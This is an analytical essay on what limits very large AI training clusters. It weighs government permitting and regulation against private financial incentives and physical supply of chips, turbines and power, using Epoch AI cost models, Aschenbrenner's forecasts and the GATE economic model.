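# What limits very large AI training clusters: government barriers or private financial incentives?

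## What a very large training cluster is, and how to tell which limit binds

An AI training cluster is a large set of specialized chips connected so that they can train one model together, at one site or several linked sites. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, and some forecasters expect a single cluster costing about $1 trillion, including its power supply, around 2030. Some people say firms would build it if governments let them, others doubt that the profit would justify the cost, and others expect chips, turbines and skilled workers to run out first. A government that wants more or less computing capacity on its soil needs to know which limit is holding firms back, because acting on any other will have no effect.

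### What the money buys

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers or cooling towers expel it outdoors. Each processor also needs very fast memory close beside it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that this memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips. Switches and cables connect the racks into one machine. The building is fairly simple, but the electrical system is harder. It includes a substation, transformers, a grid connection or on-site generation (often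 gas turbines), and diesel generators for emergencies.

Training, the process that produces a model, runs chips through enormous amounts of data for weeks or months. The chips constantly share intermediate results, so a slow or broken link holds up the rest. Serving users, or inference, consists of millions of separate requests that a company can spread across many sites. Neither job has to happen near the customer. Epoch AI estimates that a leading model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer, while a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York. A developer can therefore build its cluster in any place that has power and will accept it, so a single town's refusal does less to limit the developer.

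The industry measures these sites by power. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its cost model converts the up-front cost into a yearly one by multiplying most capital costs by a capital recovery factor, r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The factor is 0.24 for servers and network equipment, which age fast, and 0.13 for the facility around them. Adding the running costs brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year, 60% of it for servers.

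The model assumes Nvidia GB200 servers, power entirely from the grid at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, and an average load of 71% of capacity. Under these assumptions, electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year, so doubling its price would raise the total yearly cost by only about 7%. The total depends far more on how long the chips keep earning money. It rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

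Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because some count only the power used by computing equipment, while others count the power used by the whole facility. The $38 billion figure is per gigawatt of IT power, which covers the computing equipment alone. A whole facility needs 20 to 50% more power for cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the same kind of site. Newer chips also change the figure. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips at roughly $50 billion in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. At his price, $1 trillion pays for 20 GW, compared with about 26 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. The 26 GW figure would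 be somewhat lower if the money also had to pay for power plants, which Epoch AI's model leaves out.

No existing site is close to 20 GW. The largest operating site in Epoch AI's database in late November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts (about 1.25 GW) of IT power. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it second at 946 megawatts, behind the 1,037-megawatt campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain, but both are clearly far below 20 GW. A site this large does not necessarily train a single model, since SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

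### Three explanations

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase "trillion-dollar cluster". Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that the talk in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion clusters to $100 billion ones and then to a trillion, and his chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projected one for about 2030. The chapter also bluntly states the government-barriers position. He argued that willingness to spend did not seem to be the binding constraint; companies were struggling to find power, land and permits, and the American barriers were "entirely self-made". He blamed permitting, utility regulation and environmental review, but his "self-made" barriers also include private ones, the green-energy pledges of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which each firm can drop without anyone's permission.

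People who stress private incentives weigh the return that a firm and its lenders expect against cost and risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that capital expenditure on AI would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. This spending already consumed most of the operating profit of the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Once the leading developers have absorbed the spare world supply of computing power, quadrupling their own every year would require capital expenditure to more than double annually. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Financial risk can also limit an individual firm's orders. By Patel's account, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held back on ordering computing capacity because the company could go bankrupt if revenue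 came late.

Patel himself thinks physical supply is the limit. A data center can be built in less than a year, but a chip factory takes two to three, so he expects the shortage to move back up the supply chain as demand grows. He forecasts that by 2028 or 2029 it will reach ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print advanced chips. ASML can build about 70 of these machines a year now and perhaps a little over 100 by 2030. It takes about three and a half of them to make a gigawatt of AI chips each year.

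### The counterfactual test

All of these obstacles exist, but listing them does not show which one binds. Development economists face the same problem in poor countries that lack good roads, schools and credit all at once. In *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, Rodrik observes that not all constraints bind equally and advises reformers to identify the most serious. In *Diagnosing human capital as a binding constraint to growth*, the "most binding constraint" is the distortion with the highest estimated growth yield. The same idea applies to clusters. If relaxing one limit while holding the rest fixed leads firms to build more, that limit was binding.

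In the simplest case, each limit is a ceiling on capacity, and the lowest ceiling binds. Suppose the rules allow 3 gigawatts, investors will fund 5, and suppliers can equip 4. Firms then build 3. More funding would add nothing, and abolishing the rules would raise the total only to 4, because suppliers couldn't equip any more. Counting the whole 2-gigawatt gap between what the rules allow and what investors would fund as the gain from reform would therefore overstate it.

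Many real limits, though, raise costs rather than cap a cluster's size. A slow permit or a scarce turbine makes a project more expensive, which lowers the return and so shrinks F. Several limits can reduce F at the same time, so it makes more sense to ask how much each one contributes than to look for a single cause.

The table leaves suppliers aside and crosses permission with profit.

| | Sponsors and lenders expect a profit | Sponsors and lenders expect a loss |
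|---|---|---|
| **Government permits the project** | Firms build it, if suppliers can deliver | Nobody builds it. A large enough subsidy would change that; further deregulation that leaves costs alone would not |
| **Government forbids the project** | Nobody builds it. Lifting the ban would change that; a subsidy would not | Nobody builds it. Neither lifting the ban nor a subsidy is enough alone |

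Banning a project that nobody would fund changes nothing, and neither does subsidizing one that the law forbids. Reports of blocked projects can therefore overstate the effect of government barriers, because a blocked project may have been unprofitable anyway, and its sponsor has little reason to admit that it lacked funding. Counts of refusals can understate that effect, because a firm that expects a refusal may never apply.

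Statements by executives help a little. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. This is the right kind of counterfactual claim, but it comes from an interested party, and government may or may not have caused the energy shortage. Nobody can run the test itself on a trillion-dollar project. The nearest substitutes are what firms pay to get around a limit, how places with different rules compare, and what happens after a rule changes.

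### Delay, size and date

Singapore paused data center construction between 2019 and 2022, then allowed it again under strict efficiency requirements. IFP reported in 2024 that the Dublin area had a ban on new data centers until 2028. Whether such measures delay, move or prevent a project depends on whether its sponsor waits, goes elsewhere or gives up. The builders of Colossus 2 placed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Land clearing began in February 2025, and the site had reached 946 megawatts by the middle of June 2026. If approval in Tennessee was the obstacle, it changed where the turbines went but didn't stop the project.

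Delay still costs money. On the cost figures above, the servers of a one-gigawatt site cost about $5 billion a year, or $14 million a day, whether or not they have electricity. A developer that expects the delay can order the chips later and avoid most of that cost. But one that fears a rival will finish first may abandon the project over a two-year delay.

A single giant cluster also differs from the total of all the chips a firm controls. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW by its own public figures, all rented from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts research, training and inference together in OpenAI's use of it. A firm could spend a trillion dollars over some years and never have a trillion-dollar cluster. Local refusals and the capacity of a regional grid mostly affect the single giant site, whereas chip output mostly affects the total. By Patel's arithmetic, the world could have about 700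 of ASML's machines by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 GW of AI chips a year if all of them were used for AI, which they won't be. A 20 GW cluster would take a tenth of one year's output at that rate. Chip output could therefore limit the whole industry and still leave enough for one trillion-dollar cluster, provided that its buyer outbid the others.

Linking sites makes it harder to say what counts as one cluster. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner granted that finding the power would be a lot easier if developers could spread training over 100 locations. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that single-site training would remain the norm for two more years, but called this far from certain. Using several sites lets developers draw on spare power wherever it is available, but they need regulatory approval in more than one place.

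Which limit binds also depends on the date. Capacity due in 2027 depends mostly on factories that already exist and orders that firms have already placed. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to increase production, TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026, with larger increases only in 2027. Sites in Epoch AI's 2025 database take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of facility power, so a permit granted in 2027 will add little capacity that year.

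After 2030 there is time to build new factories, so physical supply depends partly on private incentives, though those of suppliers rather than AI developers. ASML and its suppliers have modest expansion plans, which Patel says is because the work is hard to speed up and they do not believe demand will be as large as AI developers say. More time makes it easier to expand, but somebody would still have to persuade these firms that the demand is coming, or pay them in advance.

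### Which obstacles count as government

A government barrier is a law, permit, zoning decision, moratorium, utility rule or export control that stops, delays or raises the cost of a project its sponsors want to build. For example, the US Clean Air Act imposes major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within hours, which according to Epoch AI is probably why diesel remains a backup.

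ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data center costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, but American export controls leave the Chinese one with less efficient hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Much of that gap is due to size, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Horinger at 170 megawatts. Horinger also delivers about two fifths as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2 did at 946 megawatts. The controls more plausibly explain this per-megawatt difference than the difference in size.

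The output of chip, memory and turbine factories and the number of trained electricians are private limits rather than government barriers, even where a government could help with money or training. A company's own climate pledge is also a private limit.

Both government and private decisions limit electricity supply. An American utility is usually a private company with a local monopoly, and a state commission approves its prices. Its grid connection queue, the list of projects waiting for the utility or grid operator to study and approve them, reflects official rules, but also missing equipment and the utility's own caution. According to IFP, utilities hesitate to build power lines and substations for one data center because the equipment may far outlast it. An Ohio utility responded to this commercial risk by proposing that data centers pay for 90% of the electricity they request, whether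 they use it or not, a change that needs official approval.

The practical way to divide such a case is to ask who could end the wait. Any part of the wait that a regulator could remove by changing a rule, without new equipment, is a government barrier. Time spent waiting for a factory to build a transformer is a physical supply limit. But if the utility hasn't ordered the transformer because it wants a guaranteed customer first, the obstacle is private incentive.

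## Forecasts of a trillion-dollar cluster and what they assume

The best-known forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster is a table that Aschenbrenner published in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He started from the cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and multiplied the size of the largest cluster by ten every two years, because the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about threefold a year. He measured size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2024) that would deliver the same computing power. The last column below adds the largest sites that Epoch AI has found since, or expects from construction already under way.

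| Year | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power | Largest site built or under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 chips, 139 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.475 million chips, 1.25 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | Meta's Hyperion: 3.7 million chips; Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin: 2.26 GW |
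| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

### Size, cost and power

The rows for 2024 and 2026 have held up well, and the cost was about right too. Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle campus at $35 billion when it held roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents. But these are whole sites, and the table is about training clusters. Three companies share Colossus 2, and *Frontier training power draw*, Poleg's chart based on a public database of models, puts the largest single training run at just over 100 megawatts. The chart covers only models with estimates, so the largest actual run may be bigger. Still, no known training run has come close to using a gigawatt.

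The table's 2028 forecast of 10 GW will probably be wrong, at least for a single site. The largest site under construction will have less than a quarter of that power. Large sites take years to build, so a 10 GW site would have to be visible by now, and Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the sites that will set size records through 2028.

A deeper problem with the power column is that it implies each gigawatt will become far cheaper. Aschenbrenner assumed one kilowatt per H100 equivalent in every year, while expecting computing power per dollar to improve by about 35% a year. Together, these assumptions cut the cost of a gigawatt from $50 billion in his 2022 row to $10 billion in his 2030 row. Nothing like that has happened, and a gigawatt still costs about $38 billion. Developers have instead been getting more computing out of each watt, with hardware efficiency rising by roughly 40% a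 year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power for each H100 equivalent. If computing power per watt improves by 40% a year for four more years, that would fall to 0.22 kilowatts, and 100 million H100 equivalents would need about 22 GW. The table's size and cost for 2030 could therefore both be right even if its power figure is more than four times too high. This matters to the dispute about government barriers because a cluster that takes over 20% of American electricity, as Aschenbrenner projected, sounds impossible without sweeping reform. A 22 GW cluster would take about 5%, not counting cooling.

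### Would firms pay?

Aschenbrenner's argument that firms will pay for such clusters depends on AI revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the six months to February 2024. If that pace continued, a large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. To show that this was plausible, he pointed to Microsoft Office, which had around 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect about $140 billion a year. He thought firms with that much revenue would each invest many hundreds of billions of dollars.

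Beyond that point, his forecast relied on artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so software that replaced even a fraction of them could pay for the cluster. He added that governments might step in for national security reasons. As precedents, he cited British railways, on which private investors spent about 40% of a year's GDP over the 1840s, and the nearly $1 trillion that telecom companies invested between 1996 and 2001. Those cases show that private investors can finance construction on this scale, but not whether they got their money back.

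AI spending has run ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, half the annual rate that Epoch AI estimates. Willingness to pay was therefore no obstacle to sites costing tens of billions of dollars, but this is weaker evidence about a trillion-dollar site. *Situational Awareness* assumes that the world will invest $8 trillion a year in AI by 2030, of which a trillion-dollar cluster would take an eighth. At today's rate, the cluster would take a full year's worldwide AI investment. When Aschenbrenner wrote that each tenfold increase in investment seemed to pay for itself, his main completed example was GPT-4's $500 million cluster.

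### Gas, turbines and rules

Aschenbrenner expected power to be the biggest constraint on supply, and he proposed natural gas as the solution. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate just under 150 GW, or 250 GW in more efficient combined-cycle plants. He reckoned that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. His own ratios give between 1,400 and 2,400 wells, but the same rigs could drill even 2,400 in 20 months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He concluded that climate pledges and regulation stood in the way, so he asked for exemptions from federal environmental review, faster permits for transmission lines and federal authority to override utility regulation.

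The calculation shows that fuel is not the limit, but not that rules are, because gas is no use without turbines and the chapter names no project that a rule had stopped. Aschenbrenner admitted that building enough turbines would be the harder part. This part of his argument has aged worst, since the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years by May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions. The review fairly credits him with seeing early that power would become the industry's main worry and with expecting data centers to burn gas on site. But firms' agreement that power is scarce doesn't show that government caused the shortage.

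*Thoughts on the AI buildout* reports that the three largest turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW of gas turbines over five years, so the cluster in Aschenbrenner's table would have taken all of them. Repealing a law doesn't shorten the wait for turbines, but the essay suggests that hyperscalers might do so by offering turbine makers much higher margins to expand faster. Chips make up 60 to 70% of a data center's cost, so a buyer can pay a lot extra for the rest without ruining the project. To that extent, the turbine shortage also depends on private incentives.

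Chips worried Aschenbrenner less, although he named memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as the near-term bottlenecks. About a year of TSMC's most advanced production could supply the trillion-dollar cluster if all of it went there. To meet the whole industry's demand in 2030, TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at around $20 billion each. He suspected that the biggest roadblock might be "TSMC not even trying", because the company expected much slower growth in demand. That suspicion is consistent with Patel's account of cautious chip suppliers, but it counts against the claim that the barriers are entirely self-made in America, because American permit reform would not change how much demand TSMC expects.

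### What the engineering studies take for granted

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether the computing power used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated how large a run each of four limits (power, chips, data and latency) would allow, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It estimated that chip factories could supply between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents, enough for a run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Its estimate for data, based on about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web plus images, video and audio, was 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of a computation, limits how much work a run can finish in a given time, however many chips it has.

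*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, though its estimates have very wide ranges. Power and chip production were the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported at the time. The paper assesses technical feasibility. It assumes a developer who wants to build and has the money, and examines what the world could supply.

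The Asterisk magazine article *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* converts the result into a number of chips. A run of that size would need 20 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, then among the largest open models. At the 0.22 kilowatts per chip calculated above, they would draw about 4.4 GW, close to the five in the title. The article attributes the chip shortage to high-bandwidth memory and packaging, where expansion requires expensive plants and highly skilled workers. Its chip estimate assumes the buyer has the money and does not consider permits. At the $25,000 an H100 then cost, 20 million would cost $500 billion, though newer chips would bring that down.

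In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, published *Scaling Intelligence*. It projects power demand from the growth in training compute and cluster size, and concludes that the largest single training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 GW. The projection assumes that trends continue and that developers keep finding the money. It doesn't test whether regulators would approve the sites. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that much capacity would cost between $150 billion and $610 billion, well short of a trillion dollars even at the top end.

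An earlier study, released by Epoch AI in April 2025, implies a later date. It found that the power needs and hardware costs of leading AI supercomputers had both been doubling every year. If those trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. At the same rate, the cost would reach $1 trillion in the autumn of 2032, when the system would need 45 GW. The researchers thought that firms could probably get the chips and the capital but might run short of power. They did at least weigh money against power, but they based their judgment about capital on spending at a much smaller scale.

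Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates what a national project could do with government funding and the country's chips under one organization. Such a project could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about three years sooner than the earlier projection, while spending a smaller share of GDP each year than NASA did during Apollo. Pooling the chips alone would bring progress forward by about a year. If that is right, the largest cluster is limited partly because rival firms divide the chips among themselves. This division is neither a government barrier nor a shortage of money, and Aschenbrenner doesn't include it in his account of the obstacles.

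None of these studies can settle the dispute between government barriers and private incentives, because each assumes that at least one of them is not a limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* comes closest to saying so. It considers growth through 2030 feasible, but its list of the most credible reasons that growth might not happen includes investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy, with no ranking.

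### What $1 trillion buys, and when

At $38 billion a gigawatt, $1 trillion buys 26 GW, roughly a quarter of the 100 GW in Aschenbrenner's table. The full 100 GW would cost $3.8 trillion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion a gigawatt from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. At those prices, $1 trillion buys between 17 and 29 GW, still far below 100 GW. Including gas plants at Aschenbrenner's price of about $1 billion a gigawatt lowers the total from 26 GW to about 25, though he quoted that price before the turbine shortage.

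In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the record for the most powerful AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, most recently reaching 946 MW that June. Reaching 26 GW from there would take log₂(26,000 / 946), or about 4.8, doublings. At ten months each, that is 48 months, so a single site would reach 26 GW in the middle of 2030. Starting from Colossus 2's newer figure of 1,246 MW gives almost the same date.

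The record computing capacity for a single site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that rate continues from Colossus 2's present size, the record would reach 100 million H100 equivalents in mid-2030. Aschenbrenner's date, size and cost are therefore all still consistent with the trend.

The trend is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted it to six record events, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. The 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 8 to 13 months, which puts the 26 GW site between the summer of 2029 and the summer of 2031. The three record sites due in 2028 would be about half the size the trend predicts. When Epoch AI fitted past and projected records together and let the growth rate change, growth slowed to a doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, starting from Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.26 GW in May 2028, the largest site would not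 reach 26 GW until 2034. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five unfinished sites. In its estimates of computing capacity, by contrast, the record returns to its trend around the start of 2028.

The extrapolation also leaves out economics. If a gigawatt cost $50 billion, $1 trillion would buy only 20 GW, and the trend would reach that size four months earlier. A higher price should make the project harder to finance, but in this calculation it brings the date forward. The ten-month doubling reflects what firms built under the rules, prices and supplies of the past two years, and it will continue only as long as all three allow it.

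This trend could break if investors lose confidence or the rules tighten. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that clusters also take longer to build as they grow. The world's chip supply is a less likely cause. New computing capacity worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the largest site grows 3.3-fold, so that site takes a rising share. But its share was only about 3% in early 2026 and would still be around a tenth in 2030.

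The 26 GW covers only IT equipment. With cooling and other overhead, the site would need 31 to 39 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Such sites draw only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, but their electricity suppliers must be able to meet peak demand.

Announcements usually quote the larger number, and they quote it for the finished campus rather than the part already running. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts, planned to run on their own off-grid power supply. Comparing such plans with Epoch AI's records of operating IT power makes growth look much faster than it is.

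### One site or several

A trillion-dollar cluster could be spread across several sites. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training accounted for only about a third of AI power demand. Another third went to experiments and the rest to inference, which developers can easily spread out. IFP expected even training to be spread out, with the largest clusters of 2030, at around 5 GW, spanning several data centers and perhaps several regions. Training across separate campuses was still uncommon in 2026, though according to Epoch AI developers had done it on clusters smaller than the leading ones. No one has shown that the method works as well at 26 GW.

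If it does, the cluster could be built as twelve sites the size of Fairwater Wisconsin, which would total about 27 GW, slightly more than the cluster needs. Each would still be a very large customer for its utility, but none would need more electricity than New York City. The power of the largest single site could then stop growing while clusters kept getting bigger, so a slowdown in Epoch AI's power trend would not by itself show that developers had hit a limit.

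The effect on permits depends on how many sites the developer can choose from. Suppose each site has an 80% chance of approval, independently of the others. A developer who needs one particular site has an 80% chance of success, but one who needs twelve particular sites has only a 7% chance, because a single refusal would stop the project. If the developer can apply at 18 sites and build on any twelve that are approved, the chance rises to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but in general, having spare candidate sites takes away most of any one town or county's power to block the cluster.

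Applying in more places costs money, and the full cluster has to wait for the twelfth approval. The advantage also depends on refusals being independent. A statewide moratorium can remove several candidate sites at once, and a national rule can remove all of them. Linking sites doesn't help a developer who can't get turbines or chips, because a cluster spread across twelve sites needs as many as a cluster on one.

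## Economic theory: would firms spend a trillion dollars if allowed?

A developer with twelve approved sites and enough chips would still have to decide whether the cluster was worth the money. The standard method is to compare the up-front cost with the present value of what the cluster will earn, where a dollar that arrives in five years counts for less than a dollar today. The firm should build if

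p × M × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r ≥ K

Here K is the up-front cost, and M is the yearly margin, which is the cluster's income minus its running costs. The useful life n is the number of years until the chips can no longer earn anything. The discount rate r is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders expect. The probability that the models trained on the cluster pay off is p. If they don't, the firm in this simple version earns nothing and switches the cluster off. Slow permits and scarce turbines also affect the decision by raising K or delaying M.

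### What a cluster has to earn

A one-gigawatt cluster costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If success is certain, the chips last five years and the discount rate is 8%, the firm must recover about a quarter of the up-front cost each year. That is $9.5 billion, or about $10.4 billion with running costs. A $1 trillion cluster, which would be about 26 GW, would have to bring in about $274 billion a year, with $250 billion going to repay the investment and $24 billion to run the site. That is nearly twice what Aschenbrenner imagined Microsoft collecting from an AI add-on to Office.

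This calculation assumes the whole site wears out with the chips, but buildings and substations last much longer. In Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, $14 billion of the $44 billion cost of a gigawatt was for things other than computing hardware. Epoch AI uses separate lifetimes for servers and buildings to reach its figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Doing the same here lowers the requirement for the trillion-dollar cluster to about $224 billion. The owner can also install a second generation of chips without paying for the building again.

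The next table shows the yearly income, in billions of dollars, that a $1 trillion cluster needs if success is certain. It keeps the simplification and varies chip lifespan and the discount rate.

| Useful life | 8% | 12% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 412 | 440 | 462 |
| 5 years | 274 | 301 | 322 |
| 7 years | 216 | 243 | 264 |

The useful life of the chips matters more than the cost of capital. Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 15% adds $48 billion a year to the five-year case, while shortening the chips' life by two years adds $138 billion. The price per gigawatt barely changes the total, since the firm has to repay $1 trillion in any case. But each gigawatt must earn $9.7 billion a year at Bernstein's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, and $15.9 billion a year at $60 billion, the top of Nvidia's range.

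The formula also assumes that the margin stays the same until the chips stop working, but newer chips undercut older ones every year. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its capacity or usefulness a year. If the margin shrinks at that rate, the firm needs a first-year margin of (r + 0.30) × K, or $380 billion at 8%, followed by $266 billion in the second year and $186 billion in the third. A firm whose new chips sit idle for a year waiting for electricity therefore loses the year with the largest margin.

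*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) uses a simpler payback rule, which adds up depreciation, running costs and a charge for the capital still tied up. On the figures above, one gigawatt would need $11.5 billion in revenue in its first year and $9.1 billion in its fifth, so the two methods give similar results. The paper warns that investors may assume long useful lives, high utilization and lasting pricing power, and get none of them.

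The risk of failure changes the numbers most. If the models have an even chance of paying off, the successful ones must earn twice the margin, which raises the income needed in the five-year case to about $525 billion a year. Failure is rarely total, because the owner can rent out the chips. If a failed project still recovered half its cost, the income needed would drop to about $400 billion a year. A firm also has to avoid counting the same risk twice, because a lender who charges 15% on the grounds that the project might fail has already allowed for some of the risk that p measures.

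M is the hardest number to estimate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Two people who believe forecasts at opposite ends of this range could both use the formula correctly and disagree completely about the cluster.

### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

The argument that firms should spend far more than they do starts from wages. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put worldwide labor compensation at about $50 trillion a year. The $274 billion that a trillion-dollar cluster needs is about 0.5% of that. If AI can do most human work, the potential gain is so large that the cluster looks cheap.

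GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates how much the world should spend if that is true. It models a feedback loop in which investment buys chips and pays for research that makes hardware and software more efficient. Developers use some of the added computing power to train larger models, which can perform a larger share of the tasks that people now do. The rest runs those models as "digital workers", which add to economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips.

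In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can perform rises with the logarithm of computing power. Automation starts at one threshold and is complete at another, and each tenfold increase in computing power between them automates about the same additional share of tasks. The thresholds are uncertain, and users of the online version can set them, along with dozens of other assumptions.

Spending quickly is expensive in the GATE model because factories and suppliers need time to expand. If x is the computing capacity added in a period as a fraction of the existing stock, GATE's formula implies that buyers pay ((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx) times the normal price, where χ sets how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3 and a period of one year, chosen here for illustration, buyers pay 1.1 times the normal price for added capacity if the stock grows by 10%, 2.3 times if it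 doubles, and 7 times if it quadruples. The model represents limits on physical supply as a rising price rather than a fixed ceiling, and its default version doesn't include permits.

A social planner makes the decisions. This imaginary official controls the whole economy and divides output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximize the present value of what a representative household consumes. Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, or 24% of world output, which would pay for 25 clusters costing $1 trillion each.

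If full automation were worth $50 trillion a year, spending an extra $25 trillion now would pay for itself if it brought automation forward by six months, ignoring discounting and the chance of failure. Almost any plausible cost of chips looks small next to that gain, so the planner rushes despite the adjustment costs.

When Epoch AI released the model in March 2025, it gave the default result as nearly $20 trillion a year and called it unrealistic, partly because the model assumes software can replace people in physical jobs without anyone building robots. Potlogea and Ho considered the accompanying forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still concluded that the world was probably investing too little in AI, but cautioned that the model leaves out harm AI may cause.

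### Why firms spend so much less

AI investment has surged since then, but it is still about a twenty-fifth of GATE's optimum. One explanation is that investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do. GATE has an optional setting that includes this uncertainty. The planner considers several possible paths of automation that look identical at first, some of which flatten out before AI can do everything. It learns which path is real only by building bigger models.

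Potlogea and Ho tested a version of their model with a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also cut the perceived payoff from research to a tenth, to represent discoveries that benefit rivals. Together the changes reduced initial investment only from 24% to about 15% of world output. Nearly all of the reduction came from the uncertainty about automation, since the research adjustment alone had hardly any effect.

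These tests are less severe than they sound. In GATE's default simulations, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, so it booms even in the planner's bad outcome. An investor in a real cluster fears a much worse outcome, in which its model earns little because a competitor's is better or cheaper. The planner can also spread any loss over the whole world, whereas a company may go bankrupt.

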